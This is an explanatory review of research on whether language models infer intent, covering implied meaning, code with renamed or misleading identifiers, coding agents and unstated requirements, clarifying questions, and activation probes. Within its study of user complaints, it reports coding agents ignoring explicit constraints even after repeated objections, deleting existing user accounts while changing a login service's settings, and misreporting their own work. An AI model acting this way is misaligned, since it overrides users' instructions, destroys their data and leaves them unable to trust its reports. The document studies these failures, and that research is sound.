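| What the story adds | What Betsy probably means |
|---|---|
| She watched the whole show. | The performance was dull. |
| Alex had been too frightened to sing at the last three shows, and she knew it. | Alex managed it this time. |
| She arrived late and only saw the programme. | That is all she knows. |
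| The show was in a school hall. | The performance was dull. |

The same options would appear each time, so neither the question nor Betsy's words would reveal the answer. The school hall is included to detect models that change their answer whenever the story changes. A model would get credit only if it answered all four correctly, because one that always answered "dull" would otherwise score 50%. Researchers could also add a cancellation, as Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues did, and let models answer in their own words before showing them the options.

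The test would need new stories, and people would first have to agree on the answers. If a story leaves out something the answer depends on, even a perfect reader can only guess.

A model could still pass by association, and only examining its activations could show whether it represented what Betsy meant. But the associations would have to connect what a speaker knows and wants with what she would say, even in stories the model had never seen. Using such associations is very close to what Grice thought a hearer does.

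## Tests of whether models recover the purpose of code

Tests of implied meaning must rely on readers' judgments for their right answers. Researchers have a firmer basis for judging answers about code, because they can run a program to see what it does. They can also change the names in a program without changing its behavior, to measure how much a model's account of its purpose depends on those names.

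### The two channels of code

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, distinguish two channels through which code conveys meaning. One is the structure, meaning the operations and the order in which they run, which determines what the program does. The other consists of names and comments, which tell a human reader what the program is for. Suppose somebody renames everything in `last_three`:

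```
def f(a):
    return a[-2:]
```

Given the list 10, 20, 30, 40, this function still returns 30, 40. But nobody who saw only this version would suspect that the author might have wanted three items, because the only evidence was the original name.

Programmers rely heavily on names. *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) cites an ethnographic study in which experienced developers preferred variable names to comments as a guide to what code does. Le and colleagues left comments aside, since not all programs have them, and changed the names in four ways:

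| Scheme | What replaces the names | What `last_three` might become |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | Labels that show only the role | `method1` |
| Look-alikes | Strings that are hard to tell apart | `ll1l1ll1` |
| Words from another field | For example, medical terms | `glucagon_d6` |
| Misleading names | Names that suggest different behaviour | `compute_max` |

### Summaries of renamed code

In one example, Le and colleagues gave GPT-4o a Python program for Minesweeper, a game in which the player uncovers squares on a grid while avoiding hidden mines. With the original names, such as `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won`, GPT-4o identified the game and described how it starts and proceeds and how a player wins. After the renaming, it described the code line by line as changes to a grid and its neighbouring cells, and didn't mention a game.

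They then tested four models on two collections of programs. ClassEval contains Python classes, which are bundles of related functions called methods, and most of its names are descriptive. LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming-competition problems. GPT-4o scored every summary out of 100. These are the scores before and after renaming:

| What the model summarised | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
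|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval, whole class | 87.3 → 58.7 | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 86.2 → 66.4 |
| ClassEval, single method | 65.9 → 44.6 | 55.9 → 49.6 | 56.2 → 51.9 | 56.0 → 48.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 73.4 → 70.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |

Summaries of whole classes lost between 11 and 29 points, while those of competition code lost about 3 on average. Variable names in competition programs convey little to begin with, as their median length is about two characters, compared with about eight in ClassEval. The structure of these programs is also often enough to show their purpose. For example, one function pairs each character of a string with its counterpart at the other end and sets both to whichever comes first in the alphabet. The result is always a palindrome, and the summaries described it as one whatever the variables were called.

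GPT-4o was both a subject and the judge. It may have rated its own summaries too highly, which makes comparisons between models less reliable, but that wouldn't easily explain why its scores fell furthest. A more serious problem is that the judge compared each summary with a reference description of the original program, which may include information that is no longer in the code. If a class adds and subtracts numbers, its structure may not show whether they are bank balances or points in a game. Part of the fall therefore reflects missing information rather than poor reading.

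In *More Context, Mixed Results*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) tested how well three models could restore the original names in 51 Java projects from the remaining code. In one example, a model correctly restored the name `isReadable` to a method called `g`, which finds a file and checks that a program can read it. Under the best conditions, models recovered 16.42% of names exactly. This standard is strict, since a model gets no credit for `logger` if the programmer wrote `log`. But names from outside libraries, such as `canRead`, stayed in place, which made the task easier.

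Models may also make poor use of the structure in code. According to *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025), random names lowered the summary scores of a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters by 15.2%. The scores of a model of the same size that also received a graph of the program's structure fell by only 0.3%. The structure must have contained much of what the summaries needed, but the text-only model failed to extract it.

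### Predicting what a program returns

Names should make no difference when the task is to predict a program's output, since the computer would return the same result under any of the four schemes. Yet in a first experiment by Le and colleagues, correct predictions fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench. They then repeated the test with each scheme separately, on the more complicated programs. Averaging their results over the four models gives these percentages:

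| Names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Placeholders | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| Look-alikes | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| Words from another field | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Misleading names | 81.1 | 87.2 |

The look-alike names did the most damage, whereas misleading names should have done the most if the models were guessing what a program does from its names. A reader who can't easily tell `ll1l1ll1` from `ll1ll1l1` will lose track of which variable is which, but that has nothing to do with the program's purpose. On competition code, misleading names did less harm than placeholders. The ClassEval figures come from only 37 programs, so differences of two or three points in them mean little.

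Le and colleagues suspected that familiar names helped models remember answers they had seen in training. To check, they gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model returned the answer for the original input. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike names and twice with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick showed a similar pattern, but DeepSeek V3 never did this on these programs. So names sometimes prompt a model to recall an answer instead of working it out, though this happened too rarely to be the whole explanation.

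### Whether relying on names is a mistake

Programmers choose names to tell readers what their code is for, so a reader who loses the names has lost evidence and ought to become less certain about the purpose. Le and colleagues assume that a model that truly understood a program's intent would be unaffected by new names. That seems wrong about intent, though it is a reasonable standard for a model that predicts outputs. A model that described the purpose of `last_three` and `f` with equal confidence would be misjudging at least one of them.

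Removing names from code can't show that a model relies on them too much, because careful and careless readers would both do worse without them. Misleading names are a better test, because a careful reader would compare them with the code and notice that they don't fit.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, ran this test. They replaced the names in each program with names from an unrelated one. The model then had to choose between a description of the program in front of it and a description of the program that the names came from. These are the percentages of right choices:

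| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Another program's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

The three models other than GPT-3.5 did about as well with placeholders as with the original names, so the rest of the code was enough to identify the right description. When the names came from another program, these three models chose the wrong description in 21% to 27% of cases.

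These choices are hard to defend as good interpretation, because the models gave the names too much weight. A programmer who set out to write one program is very unlikely to write a working version of a quite different one by accident, so a mismatch this large almost certainly means that the names are wrong. But someone has to deliberately create a program whose names all come from another one, so models have had little reason to learn to discount names on this scale.

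The case is less clear when there is little code to go on. In another of Shen and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 had to complete a function that began like this:

```
def even_odd_count(num: list[float]) -> float:
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
```

With its original names, the function calculated the average distance of a set of numbers from their mean. GPT-3.5 instead wrote code that counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference, and the test marked this answer as wrong. But someone shown only these two lines might well conclude that the author wanted to count even numbers and had got the first line wrong. GPT-3.5's answer fits that reading, since its code recalculated `even_count`. The published example also includes a sample result that fits only the original program, so the answer is harder to justify if GPT-3.5 was given that result.

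Shen and colleagues also asked models for the type of a variable, such as a number or a list, when the surrounding code determined it. Giving that variable a misleading name raised or lowered accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points. This was a milder test because they renamed only one variable in each program, but it suggests that models don't rely on names alone when the nearby code makes the answer clear. In the summary task, warning models that names might have been altered, or showing them examples, recovered some but not all of the lost accuracy.

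### A newer model

The models in these experiments are old. Shen and colleagues published in September 2026 but used models from 2024 and earlier, and none of the four models Le and colleagues tested is still among the leaders. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) comes closest to testing a 2026 frontier model. It is a case study of Claude Opus 4.6 on two JavaScript programs, and one person designed, ran and scored the tests.

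One of the programs arranges a diagram by making its points push each other apart, and Guzmán Lorenzo named this force `attraction`. When the code was otherwise readable, Claude noticed wrong names like this by following the signs in the calculations and corrected them in every test, though Guzmán Lorenzo ran each test only once.

He then scrambled the program's structure, encoded its names, and asked Claude to turn it back into readable code. Claude decoded the wrong names and kept them every time. But in 15 of 17 runs that kept a wrong name, its comments described the operation correctly, for example by calling a constant named `attraction` the strength of the repulsion. Claude had evidently worked out what the code did, so the names in its output are a poor measure of whether the wrong names misled it.

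Keeping the names may have been the right response, since a request to undo the scrambling can mean "restore the original text", and the original text did contain the word `attraction`. This justification doesn't apply to the runs in which the prompt included an instruction to check each name against the mathematics, and Claude still kept the wrong names in all of them. When Guzmán Lorenzo asked for a fresh implementation instead, Claude kept the wrong names in only 20% of runs on the diagram program and in none on the other. Claude's interpretation of the request seems to have mattered more than its understanding of the program.

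### How programmers fare on renamed code

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict what short Python and JavaScript functions would return. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave the same functions to seven small open models. Five of these never reached 25%. The other two and the students scored as follows, in percentages:

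| | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |

Renaming hardly changed the students' accuracy, but it added about a minute to their average of 140 seconds per question. Meaningless names had little effect on either model, while misleading names lowered both models' scores by 11 or 12 points. This agrees with Shen and colleagues' findings on purpose, but not with Le and colleagues' results for much larger models.

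The comparison is flawed because Nguyen and colleagues replaced each function's name with `myFunct` in every condition except the misleading one, so even the students who saw "original names" lacked the most informative name. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, changing a function's name damaged summaries more than changing a parameter's or a variable's name did. The students might have lost more accuracy if they had started with everything a programmer normally sees.

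Le, Nguyen and Nguyen also report that expert programmers improved from 40.5% to 55.6% when the names were misleading, and suggest that experts reason from structure. The experts were the undergraduates with the most experience, and the 55.6% appears to be 15 right answers out of 27, which is too small a sample to show that misleading names help anyone.

Names can mislead people too. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, describes an experiment he ran with Avidan on six real functions from utility libraries. Some programmers saw the original variable names, and others saw the letters a, b, c and so on. For three of the functions, the letters made no significant difference to how long people took. Several people made mistakes, all with the original names, which the original programmers had presumably meant to be helpful.

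Feitelson also discusses a classic study by Soloway and Ehrlich, who asked programmers to fill in a missing "less than" or "greater than" sign in a short program. A variable called `max` stored the result so far, but the program set it to a very large number at the start. That makes sense only if the program finds the smallest input, since no input would exceed the starting value. Either the name or the starting value had to be wrong, much as in `last_three`. Feitelson objects that this isn't a fair test of bad naming, because the two clues contradict each other and the misleading one is far more prominent than the correct one.

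None of this shows how well people would do on Le and colleagues' main task, saying what a program is for, because the students only had to predict outputs. Without human summaries of the renamed Minesweeper class, it is unclear whether a score of 58.7 is poor or about what a programmer would get.

### Checking code against its stated purpose

Renaming changes the evidence about a program without changing its behaviour. When a program has a real bug, its behaviour is wrong, though its description may be right. To find the bug, a reader has to work out what the program should do without inferring it only from what the program does.

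One way to test this is to have a model write a postcondition, which is a statement of what a function's result must satisfy, in a form that a computer can check. The model works from a description in ordinary language. Suppose that the description of `last_three` is "Return the last three readings." The model might write:

```
assert len(result) == 3
```

When the function receives 10, 20, 30, 40 and returns 30, 40, the check fails and exposes the conflict.

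Lahiri explains how to measure the quality of such a statement with a set of tests whose right answers are known. A postcondition is sound if it accepts every right answer. Its completeness is the share of wrong answers it rejects, which researchers estimate by altering the right ones. Here the right answer is 20, 30, 40, and the postcondition accepts it. Suppose that the altered answers are:

- 30, 40
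- 20, 30
- 10, 20, 30, 40
- 40, 30, 20

The postcondition rejects all but the last, which has the right length but the wrong order, so its completeness is 75%. Its soundness depends on the choice of tests. If the tests included a list with only two readings, the right answer would presumably be both of them, and the postcondition would wrongly reject that answer.

Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught about one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of bugs from large Java projects. Daikon, an older tool for detecting such conditions automatically, had missed some of them. GPT-4 wrote considerably sounder and more complete postconditions than GPT-3.5, so current models may well catch more bugs.

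This is good evidence that models can turn a stated purpose into a postcondition precise enough that faulty code violates it. The bugs were real, and a program checked the postconditions instead of another model. But Defects4J and its corrections have been public since 2014, so a model might have memorized some of the corrections. The task also states the purpose in words, so a model can write a correct postcondition by interpreting the description, without having to infer an unwritten intention.

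Recovering a function's purpose is harder when the faulty code is the only evidence. A model asked to write a postcondition for `f`, the renamed version of `last_three`, would see code that returns two items and have no reason to require three, so its check would accept the bug. Given the original name, it could at least ask whether the author wanted three. Le and colleagues have released a renamed version of ClassEval to test whether models can work out results without help from names. It suits that purpose, but a model that learned from such tests to ignore names would lose its best chance of noticing that a program doesn't do what its author wanted.

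## Whether coding agents recover what a request leaves out

A request to remove duplicates from a list, as in Lahiri's example, may mean turning 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 2, 3, 4 or into 1, 3, 4. The right choice depends on what the user wants the list for, so being better at programming doesn't help a coding agent make it. If the list holds addresses for a newsletter, she presumably wants to keep one copy of each. If it holds ticket numbers that should each have been sold once, a number that appears twice is suspect, and she may want every copy of it removed.

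An agent can work out what a request leaves out in three ways. It can look for evidence in the project, such as the code that will use the result, but this resolves only the uncertainty that the project's contents can settle. It can ask the user, if she knows the answer. It can also show her what a program would return for a particular input and let her accept or reject the output, provided she can recognise whether it is what she wanted.

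### What users object to

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish logs of their work with coding agents. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

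These figures alone don't establish that agents ask far too few questions. Many prompts, such as an instruction to save the latest changes, need no question. Some objections, such as a report that a program crashes, aren't complaints that the agent misunderstood the user. Sessions also often went well despite the objections. The language model that labelled the data gave 87.5% of sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success.

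In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (May 2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues looked more closely at what users objected to. They combined an earlier release of SWE-chat with logs from another tool, for a total of 20,574 sessions. GPT-5.4 read each session and picked out episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or wanted. An episode counted only if the developer then visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass rejected nearly half of the 29,896 candidates because the logs didn't support them, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

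| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke a constraint the developer had stated | 38.33% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% |
| Ran faulty commands | 2.87% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because about 30% of the episodes have more than one label. Each share is a percentage of episodes, and a session can have many episodes or none, so the table doesn't mean that agents misread their users in 27% of sessions, let alone 27% of requests. Broken constraints made up a growing share of the episodes over time, but the number of episodes per user message fell, so the growing share doesn't mean that the problem grew.

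GPT-5.4 attributed 44.10% of the misreadings to an underspecified request, or roughly 1,900 episodes (12% of the total). In one, a developer with a long page of memes asked, "could we paginate?" The agent made the page load more memes as the reader scrolled down. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent replied that they didn't need to. These cause labels are among the less reliable in the study. GPT-5.4 matched the experts' agreed answer on 72% of a sample of 100 episodes, and the experts had at first agreed with each other on only 65%.

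Some misreadings don't come from missing information. Another developer asked, "why is slide 2 showing landscape", and the agent changed the slides' format to remove the landscape. The developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. People often ask why something is so in order to get it changed, as when somebody asks why the window is open, and the agent wrongly inferred that kind of implied request here.

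The largest category, broken constraints, mostly doesn't involve this kind of interpretation. GPT-5.4 attributed about three-quarters of these episodes to a failure to follow a clear instruction. For example, agents ignored requests to reuse an existing to-do list or to mark tasks as done only after the developer had approved them, and sometimes carried on after repeated objections. It is impossible to tell from the logs whether the agents lost track of the instructions or knowingly departed from them.

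But the 38.33% in this category probably includes some failures to infer intent. In the example Tang and colleagues chose to illustrate it, an agent helping with a login service changed the settings in a way that deleted the existing user accounts. They say the agent should have inferred that it must preserve the accounts once the data loss became visible. That sounds more like a failure to recover an unstated intention than a breach of an explicit rule.

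The method also misses every failure that nobody mentions. If a user doesn't notice that her new function has kept a suspect ticket number, or notices and fixes it herself without comment, the log contains no episode. Tang and colleagues excluded such cases because they couldn't tell from a log why a user said nothing. This affects some categories more than others, since a disobeyed instruction is easier to notice than a misread request, which may still lead to a plausible result. The true proportion of misreadings could therefore be higher than the table suggests, though these data don't show by how much.

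### Requirements the user had not thought of

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., October 2026) introduced TiGanEval, a set of 64 tasks that test how well agents can infer missing requirements from a project. In its main example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner tells the agent, "Add a retry module to pay again." The request logs show that a payment that timed out has usually gone through, and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that does exactly what the owner said will therefore charge customers twice.

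The researchers fixed five requirements for each task in advance, and an agent can discover all of them from the project's code and records or by running experiments. The short instruction covers at most two of the five, and in 39% of the tasks it covers none. Another language model plays the user and answers questions from the user's limited understanding, so asking it what else the job requires won't reveal much. If a submission fails, the simulated user reports a consequence, such as a customer who has paid twice, and the agent can try again, up to a total of four submissions. For comparison, the agents also did every task once with a full specification.

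An agent succeeds only if it meets all five requirements. These are the success rates, in percentages, for four of the eight frontier models:

| Model | Short instruction, first submission | Short instruction, after four | Full specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |

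Across all eight models, the short instruction lowered first-attempt success by 53 to 67 percentage points. This exaggerates the drop, because an attempt counts as a success only if it meets all five requirements. With the short instruction, Kimi-K3 met 68.8% of the individual requirements on its first attempt. A model with an independent 68.8% chance of meeting each requirement would meet all five only about 15% of the time. Measured by individual requirements, the drop was smaller but still large, at 23 to 43 points across the eight models.

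The missing points are less obviously failures to read intent. The shop owner did not mean "charge each customer once" by her instruction, and she may never have considered a double charge. On Grice's account of speaker meaning, the agent that charged twice fully understood her instruction.

But intent also covers what a person wants to bring about, and in that sense the agent failed her. She wanted customers to be able to pay for their orders. Once she learns that most of the supposedly failed payments had gone through, she will say that of course she didn't want to charge those people again, and she won't feel that she has changed her mind. The requirement not to charge them twice follows from an aim she already had and a fact she didn't know. Similarly, Dr. X gave the nurse the wrong instruction because his watch had stopped.

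This suggests that we can test whether a missing requirement belongs to a user's intent by telling her the relevant fact and seeing whether she treats the requirement as obvious or as something she now has to decide. The double charge passes this test easily, but some of the 24 research tasks might not, since their hidden requirements concern matters such as which controls an experiment should have, and competent researchers can want different things. Liu and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by keeping only requirements that any reasonable owner of the project would need, and human reviewers checked that the evidence pointed to one required behaviour. The resulting requirements are sensible, but they limit TiGanEval to testing what a reasonable owner would want, rather than anything peculiar to this particular owner.

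An audit of 100 failed attempts gives a better idea of what went wrong. These are the main causes:

| Cause of failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own | 25 |
| A test run displayed the problem, but the agent didn't fix it | 21 |
| The agent fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| The agent followed the user's mistaken belief despite contrary records | 10 |
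| The agent never ran the experiment that would have settled the matter | 5 |
| A repair broke something that had worked | 4 |
| The agent got stuck in a loop or otherwise collapsed | 24 |

Only the fourth row clearly describes an agent that took the user's words too literally. In one task, the user suggests splitting database text at every comma, but some of the quoted values contain commas. A good reader would see that she wants the values separated correctly and that splitting at commas was only her idea of how to do it. Most of the other failures involve facts about the project. An agent that ignores a documented rule may have understood the user's purpose but been careless about those facts.

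How the agent treats the instruction does matter, though. Liu and colleagues also compared a prompt that told the models to treat the user's words as the complete specification with one that told them to treat the words as evidence and investigate the project. The second prompt raised the share of requirements met on the first attempt by 16 to 34 points. Because both prompts tell the models how to read the request, the study doesn't show what they would do without such guidance. Every short instruction in the study also leaves out at least three requirements, which gives an agent that distrusts all instructions an advantage it wouldn't have with a user who had already said everything that mattered. Too much initiative can also be a problem, as it was with the agent that reformatted the slides.

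Liu and colleagues had people read 100 real sessions from SWE-chat. The readers judged that 56% of the opening instructions left out something that later proved necessary, and that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added afterwards. According to the paper's appendix, the readers could base this second judgment on the project and on anything that had happened in the session up to that point, including errors, although the abstract describes the requirements as inferable from the project. An agent therefore might not have been able to infer all of that 52% before it started. It would have had to ask about the other 48% or guess.

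### Asking

An agent should ask if guessing would, on average, waste more of the user's time than the question would. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that she wants every repeated number removed, that a wrong guess would waste ten minutes, and that a question would take thirty seconds. Guessing would then waste one minute on average, so the agent should ask. If the chance were 3%, guessing would waste only 18 seconds on average, so the agent should guess. This assumes that she will notice the mistake. If she might not, a wrong guess could waste far more than ten minutes.

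Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, tested whether eleven models from 2025 and earlier asked the right questions. They made three ambiguous versions of each of 750 programming problems. One left out the goal, another left out technical conditions, and the third replaced a precise term with a vague one. A scripted user then answered the models' questions. The best model, GPT-5-Coder, identified 66% of the missing technical conditions in its first reply and had recovered 95% by the end of the conversation. It took an average of 1.49 turns to recover each condition, compared with 2.40 for the slowest model, Qwen2.5-Coder.

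These results show that models could ask useful questions when asking was nearly their whole task. They are weak evidence of when an agent would ask in ordinary work, because every problem was ambiguous and a model lost nothing by assuming so. The measures also score the questions rather than the resulting programs. The average number of turns counts only what a model recovered, so a model that got one easy answer on its first turn and missed everything else would score a perfect 1. Li and colleagues also offer a combined measure that accounts for how much the model recovered.

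Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured whether answers to clarifying questions help a coding agent complete its task. They had GPT-5 rewrite 500 real reports of software problems, leaving out some of the information. On 700 of the rewritten reports, an agent's success rate fell to 23.7%, from 43.8% with the original text. In a related set of 500, the agent received answers to questions written by GPT-5 and succeeded about 37% of the time. The samples differ, but the comparison suggests that asking questions recovered a good part of the loss.

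GPT-5 recovered the missing information but put some burden on the user, asking an average of 5.1 questions per report. Asking more questions often brought no further improvement and sometimes made the results worse, apparently because irrelevant answers interfered with the agent's work. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a much smaller model to ask only for information that was likely to matter and that a user could plausibly know. For example, a user can say which web address appears in an error message, but probably not what state the program's cache manager is in. The smaller model matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions.

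The simulated user in these experiments had the complete original report and could answer questions indefinitely, so real users would probably help less. Error messages and similar details seemed to matter more to the agent's success than a description of what the program should do instead, although the estimates were too uncertain to establish the order. Only that description conveys what the user wants, so much of the benefit of clarification may have come from learning about the problem rather than the user's intent.

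### Showing the user examples

People sometimes can't say in general terms what they want but know the right answer when they see it. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, a system that uses this ability.

1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each of which pairs an input with an expected output.
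3. The system runs every test on every candidate.
4. It shows the user the test that best divides the candidates.
5. The user says whether the test is right or wrong, or that the function needn't handle that input. In one version, she can also supply the right output.
6. The system discards every candidate that conflicts with her answer.
7. It repeats steps 4 to 6 until it runs out of useful tests or reaches a limit.
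8. It gives her the remaining programs, together with the tests she approved.

To choose a test $t$ in step 4, the system counts the candidates that pass it, $|G_t^+|$, and those that fail it, $|G_t^-|$, and calculates

$$s(t) = \frac{\min(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}{\max(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}$$

Suppose three of five candidate programs for removing duplicates keep one copy of each number, and two drop every number that appears more than once. All five turn 1, 2, 3 into 1, 2, 3, so a test that expects this scores 0 because it can't distinguish them. A test that expects 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 to become 1, 2, 3, 4 scores 2/3, because three candidates pass and two fail. The system shows the user the second test, and if she says it is wrong, the system discards the three candidates that pass it.

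This procedure can only decide between interpretations the model has already produced. If all five candidates kept one copy, the second test would also score 0, and the system would have no reason to show that test to a user who wanted something else. The candidates are most likely to all share the same reading of a request when that reading is the most common one.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested the method on 15 programmers. Each did three tasks, using a different assistant for each, and had to decide which of the suggested programs, if any, was correct. The first assistant only showed five programs, four of which were faulty. The second began by asking the participant to judge two tests, and the third by asking for the correct output for the same two inputs. Both used the answers to remove one or two of the programs.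 Participants chose correctly 40% of the time with the first assistant, 84% with the second and 64% with the third, though the difference between 40% and 64% was not statistically significant. Judging tests also made the work feel less demanding, without making it measurably slower.

Part of the improvement came from participants having fewer wrong programs to choose from. Lahiri, who worked on the study, later described the participants as professional developers, but the study's table lists nine of the fifteen as academics. Each percentage is based on only about 15 answers, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

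The study is also weaker evidence about intent than the idea behind TiCoder suggests, because the researchers told participants what the code should do. One task came from a public benchmark, which asked for a function that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". A program that accepts `aa_bb_cc` fits that description, but the benchmark's hidden tests require exactly two sequences. For the study, Fakhoury and colleagues rewrote the description to say "two sequences". The 84% therefore measures how well people could find a program that met a clear description, not how well the system discovered what they had in mind.

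Users' answers can also be wrong. In another task, participants had to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that was missing from a sorted list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw this answer in a test approved it. Of those who had to supply it themselves, half wrote 3, presumably because they had forgotten about 0, and the system then discarded the only correct program. Recognising a right answer is easier than producing one, but people might also have approved a test that gave 3 as the answer.

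Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder without human participants, using a correct program to answer in place of the user. Across four language models and two sets of programming problems, the rate at which the top suggestion was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average within five answers. This estimates how much TiCoder gains when every answer is right, but a user might overlook a case such as 0.

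Lahiri calls the broader project of turning what a user wants into statements that a computer can check "intent formalization." Unlike an approved test, which covers only one input, a postcondition covers all of them. For the user who wants every repeated number gone, he suggests a postcondition with two parts. Everything in the result must have occurred exactly once in the original list, and everything that occurred exactly once must be in the result. For 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the result 1, 3, 4 passes and 1, 2, 3, 4 fails. But 1, 1, 3, 4 also passes, even though it contains a duplicate, because neither part limits how often a number may occur in the result. A user who saw that list as an example would reject it at once, but she might read the two conditions several times without noticing that they allow it.

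### Which failures are failures to read intent

An agent misreads a user's intent if it has evidence of what she wants and draws the wrong conclusion from it. The case of the developer with the memes is a fair example, since "paginate" usually means dividing something into pages. So is the case of the developer who only wanted to know why a slide was in landscape. An agent that ignores an instruction to reuse a to-do list fails in a different way, because the instruction left nothing to infer.

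If nothing in the project shows what a user means by "remove duplicates", an agent that guesses wrong hasn't misread anything. Its mistake, if it made one, was to treat the guess as settled when a question or an example would have taken the user a few seconds. Researchers can rarely tell this mistake from misreading in real logs, because users make the same complaint about both.

The double charge is harder to classify, because the full specification in TiGanEval supplies everything at once. An experiment could instead add a single sentence to the owner's request, stating either her aim, that no customer should ever pay twice, or the fact that most of the timed-out payments had gone through. If the fact alone were enough, the agent must have already known what she wanted but not looked at the logs. That seems the likelier result for something as familiar as a double charge. If only the aim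 helped, the agent had missed what she wanted. In 21 audited attempts, a test run displayed the problem and the agent still didn't fix it. Those agents had the fact in front of them, so either they overlooked it or they didn't see why the user would care.

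## Whether models represent intent internally and act on it

An agent that fails to infer what its user wants can produce the same bad result as one that infers it correctly but does something else. To tell these cases apart, researchers look at the model's activations while it works.

### What a probe can show

A linear probe takes the activations $h$ at one point in a network, usually thousands of numbers, and calculates

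$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $g$ turns the result into a prediction, such as whether the author of `last_three` mistyped the body or left an old name in place. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$ and leaves the language model as it was.

A model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that later steps ignore. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer with 73.9% accuracy on questions the model had just got wrong.

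Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that predicts whether Gemma-2-9B, an open model, is processing a true or false statement. They split the model's activations into thousands of components and made two rankings, one by how much the probe relied on each component and one by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 12 components were in the top 100 of both. Removing components that ranked highly on both changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for those that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random ones.

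A network can also use information that is hard to read with a probe. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in pictures and found activations that affected the count even though a probe could hardly read the count from them. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

A probe can also succeed without detecting intent. It may have learned certain words rather than the intent behind them, so researchers test it on wordings it has not seen and compare it with a classifier that only counts words. It may have fit accidental patterns, which is easy with thousands of activation values per example and only a few hundred examples, so researchers also retrain it on shuffled labels to see how well it does when there is no real pattern to find. To learn whether the model uses the information, they have to change the activations,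 see whether the output changes, and check whether a random change of the same size has the same effect.

### Representing what a program does

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a small language model from scratch on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. The programs used five commands, such as `move` and `turnRight`. Before each program, the training text showed five starting grids and the grid the program produced from each one, but never the grids in between. The model learned only to predict the next token. By the end of training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

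Jin and Rinard then trained probes to predict the robot's position, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle was in front of it after each command the model wrote. A probe with one hidden layer scored 79.1 out of 100 on a combined measure of the three. This suggests that the model had learned to track the intermediate states that its training text left out.

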